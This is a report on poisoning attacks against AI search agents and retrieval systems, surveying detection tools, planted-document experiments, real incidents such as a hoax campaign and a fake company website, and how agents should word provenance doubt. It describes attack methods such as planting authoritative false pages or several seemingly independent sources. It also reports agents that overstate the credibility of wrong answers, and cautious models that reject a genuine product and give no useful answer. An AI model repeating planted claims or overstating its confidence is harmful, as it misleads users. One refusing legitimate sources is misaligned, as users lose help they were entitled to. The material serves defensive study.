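On Natural Questions, RAGCharacter's average F1 score for marking the right characters ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across attacks. A version of RAGOrigin adapted to mark passages scored 0.38–0.82, and an adapted perplexity filter scored 0.31–0.51. The test favours RAGCharacter, though, because it included only wrong answers that matched a false answer in the retrieved text, and RAGCharacter starts by searching for the answer's words. A paraphrased claim, such as a report that Warrender has changed sides, would be harder to trace.

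### Screening texts before the model answers

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that looks for poisoned texts without needing a reported error. Before the model answers, TRACE measures which words in the retrieved texts influence the model most, and flags the set if the same words recur across several texts. On a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean ones. The false alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where at least three honest texts supported the same answer, because honest agreement can look like coordinated poisoning. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies with closed models don't provide.

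Many RAG systems already get some protection from using a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results by reading each text together with the question. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a reranker reduced one older attack's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% and another's from 85.8% to 3.0%. But they showed that a stronger form of poisoning can get past rerankers with a single document. TRACE would be poorly suited to catching this attack, because it looks for repetition and a single document provides none.

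### What an agent needs to keep

An investigator can repeat these tests on web pages only if the agent kept what it read. For each answer, its record should contain:

- the text of each page, both as the server sent it and after extraction, because extraction may have removed a byline or a quotation mark
- a hash of each text, stored separately, so that an investigator can check that nobody has changed the record
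- the page's address and the time of the fetch, including the date of any cached copy
- the exact passages that the model received, in order, with their positions on the page
- the user's question, the other instructions, the model's version and the answer
- in a system with several agents, the notes that each agent passed on

The hash can't replace the text, because the investigator couldn't recover the false fare from it. It would show only that the travel guide had changed since the fetch. Storing 30 pages of 10,000 characters each takes 300,000 characters, which is less space than many photographs need. The record also contains the user's question, so the operator has to decide how long to keep it.

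With this record, an investigator could remove the saved travel guide, run the question again and see the answer change. The model's answers can vary by chance, so the investigator should run each version several times. The investigator could then report, "The false fare came from the travel guide's page as the agent fetched it on 3 June. The page now gives the correct fare." Finding out who altered the guide would take other evidence, such as the site's edit history.

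## How search agents treat false pages, and how they report doubt

A search agent that reads a false page may notice that the page is unreliable, avoid repeating its claim, and warn the user, but it doesn't always do all three. It can avoid the claim by luck, without noticing anything wrong, or notice the problem and repeat the claim anyway. Most experiments measure only whether the agent repeats the claim. They also usually plant new false pages instead of altering a real author's page, so they show how agents treat false text but not how well agents credit authors.

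### Salesforce's planted documents

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, a post by researchers at the business software company, describes a simple attack. Somebody publishes a false but authoritative-sounding document and waits for agents to find it. The team tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, as follows:

1. They had four other models answer questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions with short answers, and collected the wrong answers. This gave them 641 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one.
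2. They had gpt-oss-120B write a document in support of each wrong answer.
3. In the controlled test, they put the document directly into the results of one of the agent's first five searches.
4. In the more realistic test, they mixed the false documents with over 100,000 clean ones and let the agent search for itself.

In the controlled test, the agents returned the planted answer to about 80% of the questions, and it made little difference which search contained the false document. In the realistic test, the larger model returned the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. When each false document supported only one fact from the question, the planted answer still appeared 18.5% of the time.

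In many cases, the search probably never returned the false document, so the drop from 80% to 22.9% doesn't show that the agents became more sceptical. The 22.9% figure also somewhat overstates the harm. Accuracy fell by only 12.9 points, probably because many of the planted answers replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway.

Agents that read a false document searched less and reported higher confidence. In one of Salesforce's sample documents, Google buys Instagram, which then becomes central to Facebook's advertising strategy. A careful reader would probably notice the contradiction.

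### A direct falsehood against scattered records

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested stronger models on 100 tasks. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no document names it outright. The researchers then added one short trade review that named a different supplier.

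| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every task, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. In one set of runs, it switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks. In 58 of those, it stopped searching before it had retrieved a complete set of records.

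A simple model from the paper shows why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose that disproving the false claim takes m steps, and that before each step the agent has a probability s of stopping and accepting the claim. The chance that it gives the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20% and m is 4, the chance is 59%. Raising the agent's limit from ten searches to 100 doesn't change this, because the agent stops before using the extra searches.

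The design favours the false document, since it states an answer directly and the true records don't. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. When they gave it all the records and the false document, with no searching, it got 91 right, so it could usually work out the truth once it had the evidence.

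A general instruction to verify evidence raised the score only from 12 to 28. More specific instructions to distinguish summaries from records raised it to 64 and 67. But the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the attack looked like, which a real agent wouldn't know.

GPT-5.4 often gave the planted answer even when the false document appeared to come from a weak source. It did so on 84% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the document was a trade review, 83% when it was an audit report, and 54% when it was an anonymous forum post. The forum post also used more hesitant wording, which may partly explain the lower figure.

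### Noticing a false page and still repeating it

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents noticed false pages separately from whether they resisted them. They gave ten agents 120 shopping questions and a collection of 72,039 real web pages, and added 770 pages promoting invented brands. They wrote some of the added pages from scratch and made others by inserting text into real pages. The second method is closer to what happened to Ilse Warrender's essay.

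Each false claim came in three forms: a bare assertion, a passage in a natural-looking guide or review, and a page with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. The team ran every agent with ordinary instructions and again with a warning about manipulated pages. An agent counted as fooled if it read about an invented brand and then recommended it. A separate AI judge scored how well the agent recognised the unreliable evidence, on a scale from 0 to 2.

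The table shows four of the ten agents. Each arrow goes from the result under ordinary instructions to the result with the warning.

| Model | Fooled by a bare assertion | Fooled by a natural-looking passage | Fooled by apparent support | Noticing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% | 0.92 → 1.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% | 1.09 → 1.55 |
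| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% | 1.32 → 1.97 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% | 0.10 → 0.22 |

The warning made GPT-5.6 Sol clearly better at recognising bad evidence but barely changed how often it recommended an invented brand. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.8 had an almost perfect noticing score, but apparent support still fooled it a third of the time.

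The scoring may explain part of this gap. Bi and colleagues counted weak recommendations such as "worth considering" as failures. An answer that listed an invented brand but added that its reviews were impossible to verify could therefore score well on noticing and still count as fooled. That answer would be much better for the user than an unqualified recommendation, but both count equally toward the fooled rate.

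Agents can also become better at resisting false pages without becoming better at noticing them. For two models, the study compared agents that ran their own searches with agents that were given the top pages from a single search. Agents that searched for themselves made fewer false recommendations in every comparison, but searching had little clear effect on the noticing score.

The warning also added 1.8 searches or page reads per question and raised the number of tokens by about a quarter on average, and by 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier benchmark, *SafeSearch* (2025), likewise found that reminders gave limited protection across 300 test cases.

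### Several sources that seem to agree

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They changed the search results to promote a particular product or service, then counted how often the agent recommended it. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Text hidden in a page's code rarely worked, much as in the tests of embedded instructions, but false evidence in plain view worked far better.

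One false source misled Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time, two seemingly independent ones 55%, and three 77%. Copies of a single source had no such effect. The model apparently discounted obvious repetition but not several different-looking pages from one attacker. Counting origins instead of pages should prevent this mistake.

Two models can resist false pages equally well for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4 mini, fooled only 0.8% of the time, searched little and seemed to rely on what it already knew. Such knowledge would help less with a new product. In a small extra test consistent with this explanation, the researchers promoted invented add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent AI assistant, and GPT-5.4 mini recommended installing them in all ten cases.

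### Confidence scores as reports of doubt

Some experiments also ask agents how sure they are. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles and put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, but its stated confidence stayed high. In one case, GPT-4o read only the false article and gave the wrong legal penalty with 90% confidence, although at least four other articles contained the right figure.

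These models are old by now, but the questions weren't unreasonably hard. People using the same search tool answered 98% of them correctly without the false article and 93% with it. That comparison used only 50 questions, and people answered each one under both conditions, so memory may have helped them.

An agent can also be too doubtful. After ten searches and page reads, the model o1 replied that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained the answer.

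Asking an agent to check its own answer helps least when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues, who ran the 13-model test, had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology on a scale from 0 to 1. Misled models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while a separate AI auditor rated the same answers 0.30. When models had resisted the attack, the averages were close, at 0.80 from the models and 0.75 from the auditor.

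A confidence score is also a poor way to report uncertainty about provenance. A user who reads "90% confident" can't tell whether the remaining doubt is about the ferry's passenger figures or about who wrote the paragraph.

| Experiment | Noticing | Resisting | Telling the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | No | Yes | Only a confidence score |
| *DRNOISE* | No | Yes | No |
| Bi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Defines a score for whether confidence fits the evidence, but leaves it out of the main results |
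| Chen and colleagues (13 models) | Only in examples | Yes | Ratings of the answer's credibility |
| Shah and Ozgur | No | Yes | Only a confidence score |

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing attribution. Its benchmark checks whether an agent's sources are independent and whether the agent identifies and attributes conflicts. According to the paper, a citation can support a claim without showing either.

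None of the five experiments in the table gave the agents' answers to human readers, so they can't show whether people understand a warning about a page's origin, ignore it, or stop trusting the whole answer. The AI auditor rated misled answers as less credible than sound ones, but its ratings are weak evidence of how a person in a hurry would judge them.

### A false death and a fictional oil company

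A similar failure occurred outside the laboratory in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search answer falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from JD Vance, and that Vance had died too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to the AI's tendency to combine sources badly and partly to a campaign by the subreddit r/poisonai, whose members post false stories for AI systems to pick up. By August the group had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison.

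DuckDuckGo uses several companies' models, including gpt-oss-120B, the larger model in Salesforce's test. It isn't clear which one wrote the answer.

A few invented posts could outweigh the web's extensive accurate reporting about Trump because, before the hoax, nobody had a reason to write that the president had not died of rabies. As in the supplier task, the false claim was direct and the evidence against it was indirect. An agent could still have used that evidence. If a president had died, every major news organisation would have reported it, so the absence of such reports was close to proof that the story was false.

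In the other incident, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, was about to publish a story about a Texas businessman when its reporters found a website for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company he had incorporated. The site, which was fictional, claimed more than 850 employees and oil storage at six hubs around the world. One reporter describes "a brief flash of panic" that the team had missed a major business.

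They then checked the site's claims:

- They found no trace of the executives elsewhere, and the links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead.
- The company's Texas phone numbers also appeared online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctors' office. None of them worked when the reporters called.
- The page's code contained a leftover message telling the user to request a missing feature in the next prompt.
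- The domain dated from that year and led to Hostinger, a company that sells an AI website builder.

Google's AI Overview described the company as genuine and listed it among the recent winners of an industry award. Google replied that for uncommon searches like this one, there may be no high-quality page to find. That reasonably explains why the false page ranked well, but not why the answer presented the site's claims as fact.

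"According to Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals" would not have been a safe attribution either, because ProPublica couldn't find out who had built the site or why. The site listed the office address of the businessman's refinery company, whose lawyer had written to Hostinger to deny any connection. A better sentence would be "A website in the company's name claims more than 850 employees, but its listed executives and phone numbers could not be confirmed." This wording leaves open whether the company, an impostor or somebody testing the website builder wrote the text.

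### Why a warning sign is not proof

A leftover message from an AI website builder is suspicious, but many honest small businesses use these tools. The chance that a page with a warning sign has been altered depends on how often that sign appears on legitimate pages and how common altered pages are.

Suppose that 0.5% of pages are altered, and that a check flags 80% of altered pages and 2% of unaltered ones. Of 100,000 pages, 500 are altered and the check flags 400 of them. It also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 unaltered pages. The probability that a flagged page is altered is therefore

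400 ÷ (400 + 1,990) = 16.7%

This is more than 30 times the original 0.5%, so the flag is useful. But five out of six flagged pages are unaltered, so an agent that reported every flagged page as hacked would usually be wrong, even though its check looks quite accurate.

A page that passes the check may still be altered. The check misses 100 altered pages, about 0.1% of the 97,610 it doesn't flag.

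Now suppose that the agent runs a second, independent check with the same error rates on the flagged pages. It flags 80% of the 400 altered pages, which is 320, and 2% of the 1,990 unaltered ones, which is about 40. The probability becomes

320 ÷ (320 + 39.8) = 88.9%

Two such checks are enough for an agent to write that somebody has probably altered the page, but not that somebody certainly has.

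Real detectors can have much higher false-alarm rates. In tests of TRACE, the detector of poisoned texts, Chen and colleagues found that using ten texts per set instead of five raised the detection rate from 88% to 99%, but also the false-alarm rate from 13% to 58%. If one set in 200 were poisoned, a flagged set would have a 3.3% chance of being poisoned with five texts and only a 0.9% chance with ten.

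### Checks that make the same mistakes

The 88.9% figure is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the second check flags exactly the same pages as the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 16.7%. This could easily happen if an agent asks the same model twice whether a paragraph looks suspicious.

Partial overlap between the checks' false alarms also matters. Suppose the second check flags 320 of the 400 altered pages but repeats half of the first check's false alarms because both react to the same unusual feature. It then flags 995 unaltered pages, so the probability that a page flagged by both checks was altered is 320 ÷ 1,315, or 24.3%. An agent that assumed the checks were independent would report near certainty of tampering when the page is probably unaltered.

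The sixth paragraph of the Warrender essay contradicts the title and the other eight paragraphs, and it is newer than they are. All three warning signs would also appear if Warrender had changed sides and hurriedly revised one paragraph, so an agent shouldn't treat them as independent evidence of tampering. Evidence that an honest revision wouldn't produce, such as a hidden instruction supporting the new paragraph or a statement from Warrender about a break-in, would add much more to the case for tampering.

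### What false alarms cost honest sites

In the worked example, an agent that discarded every flagged page would lose about five unaltered pages for each altered one. If it reads 30 unaltered pages for a report, there is a 45% chance (1 − 0.98 to the power of 30) that the check flags at least one of them and the report contains an unnecessary warning. Readers might soon learn to skip such warnings.

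There is some direct evidence that cautious models reject genuine sources. In the OpenClaw test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was never fooled in the main experiment, was also asked ten questions with no false pages in the search results. It rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of them, although the product is real, and gave no useful answer to any of the ten. GPT-5.4 mini rejected nothing in the same test, but it was also the model that recommended all ten invented add-ons.

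These ten questions cover only one product, so they don't show how often Claude rejects honest sites in general. It rejected none in 11 questions about another AI agent and ordinary developer tools. The stakes also seem to matter. When the researchers changed the request in four of the OpenClaw cases so that the add-on would only read information, the false rejections stopped, although most of the answers were still not useful.

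Bi and colleagues' results are more reassuring about general warnings. On collections with no false pages, the warning barely changed the average usefulness of the ten agents' answers, which was 1.42 out of 2 with the warning. But an answer can still be useful to the shopper if it leaves out an honest brand, so this score may not reflect the harm to that brand's owner.

Attackers can also exploit false alarms. If a suspicious comment under Warrender's essay were enough to make agents discard the page, somebody who dislikes the essay could post one instead of breaking into the site. An agent can reduce this risk by doubting only the passage the evidence concerns.

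### Matching the words to the evidence

Ordinary hedges often express the wrong doubt. "Warrender reportedly wants the ferry to close" still attributes the opinion to Warrender. "This information may be inaccurate" casts doubt on the passenger figures, which are correct, and doesn't mention that someone else may have written the paragraph. A sentence about provenance needs to identify the suspect passage and distinguish where it appeared from who wrote it.

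The strength of the wording should also follow the evidence:

| What the agent has found | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | "Ilse Warrender writes that …" |
| One check flagged the page, and most pages it flags are unaltered | An ordinary credit, after a closer look at any passage that matters to the answer |
| Two independent checks flagged the page | "Somebody has probably altered this page" |
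| Older copies contain different text | "The page contained this paragraph on 20 April, but copies from before March do not" |
| The author confirms a break-in | "An intruder added this paragraph, according to Warrender" |

An agent should give a percentage only if somebody has measured the check's error rates on similar pages. Nobody has measured them on single paragraphs from personal essays, so "there is an 89% chance that Warrender didn't write this" would be false precision.

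### Three answers about the ferry

The user asked what local writers think about the Port Ansel ferry. Suppose the agent fetched Warrender's essay on 20 April 2026 and compared it with the five snapshots from three archives.

A careless answer is "Ilse Warrender, who once defended the ferry, now thinks the council should let it go." The word "now" presents a paragraph of unknown origin as Warrender's current opinion.

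An overcautious agent might answer, "Hackers may have taken over Ilse Warrender's website, so nothing on it is reliable and I can't say what Warrender thinks." This is also misleading, because the agent has no direct evidence of hackers and has good evidence that Warrender wrote the rest of the essay. The answer casts suspicion on the whole site and hides an argument Warrender really made. If an intruder did change the paragraph to weaken support for the ferry, the answer helps the intruder do that.

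A good answer is:

"Ilse Warrender's March 2024 essay 'Keep the Ferry' argued that the council should keep paying for the ferry. Copies in two separate archives support this. When I fetched the page on 20 April 2026 at 14:10 UTC, its sixth paragraph supported giving up the ferry. That paragraph replaced an earlier one between 2 and 17 March 2026. I compared five archived copies and looked for a correction note or a statement from Warrender, but found neither, so I don't know who wrote the new paragraph."

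The good answer credits Warrender only with the argument the independent copies support, and it gives that argument's date, since an essay from 2024 can't prove what someone thinks in 2026. It describes the doubtful paragraph as text that appeared on a page at a stated time. The user can open the same snapshots and check the comparison. The answer also lists what the agent looked for and didn't find, so the user knows that asking Warrender would be the most useful next step.

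If the user wants only one sentence, the agent can write, "Ilse Warrender's 2024 essay defends the ferry, though its page now also contains a paragraph of uncertain origin that supports closing the ferry." If the user asks about passenger numbers, the agent can report that they have fallen by a third and cite the council's figures, without mentioning Warrender.

If Warrender replies a week later and confirms a break-in, the agent can add that an intruder wrote the paragraph. If Warrender did change sides, the careless answer was right by chance. The good answer was accurate in either case because it left open who had written the paragraph.
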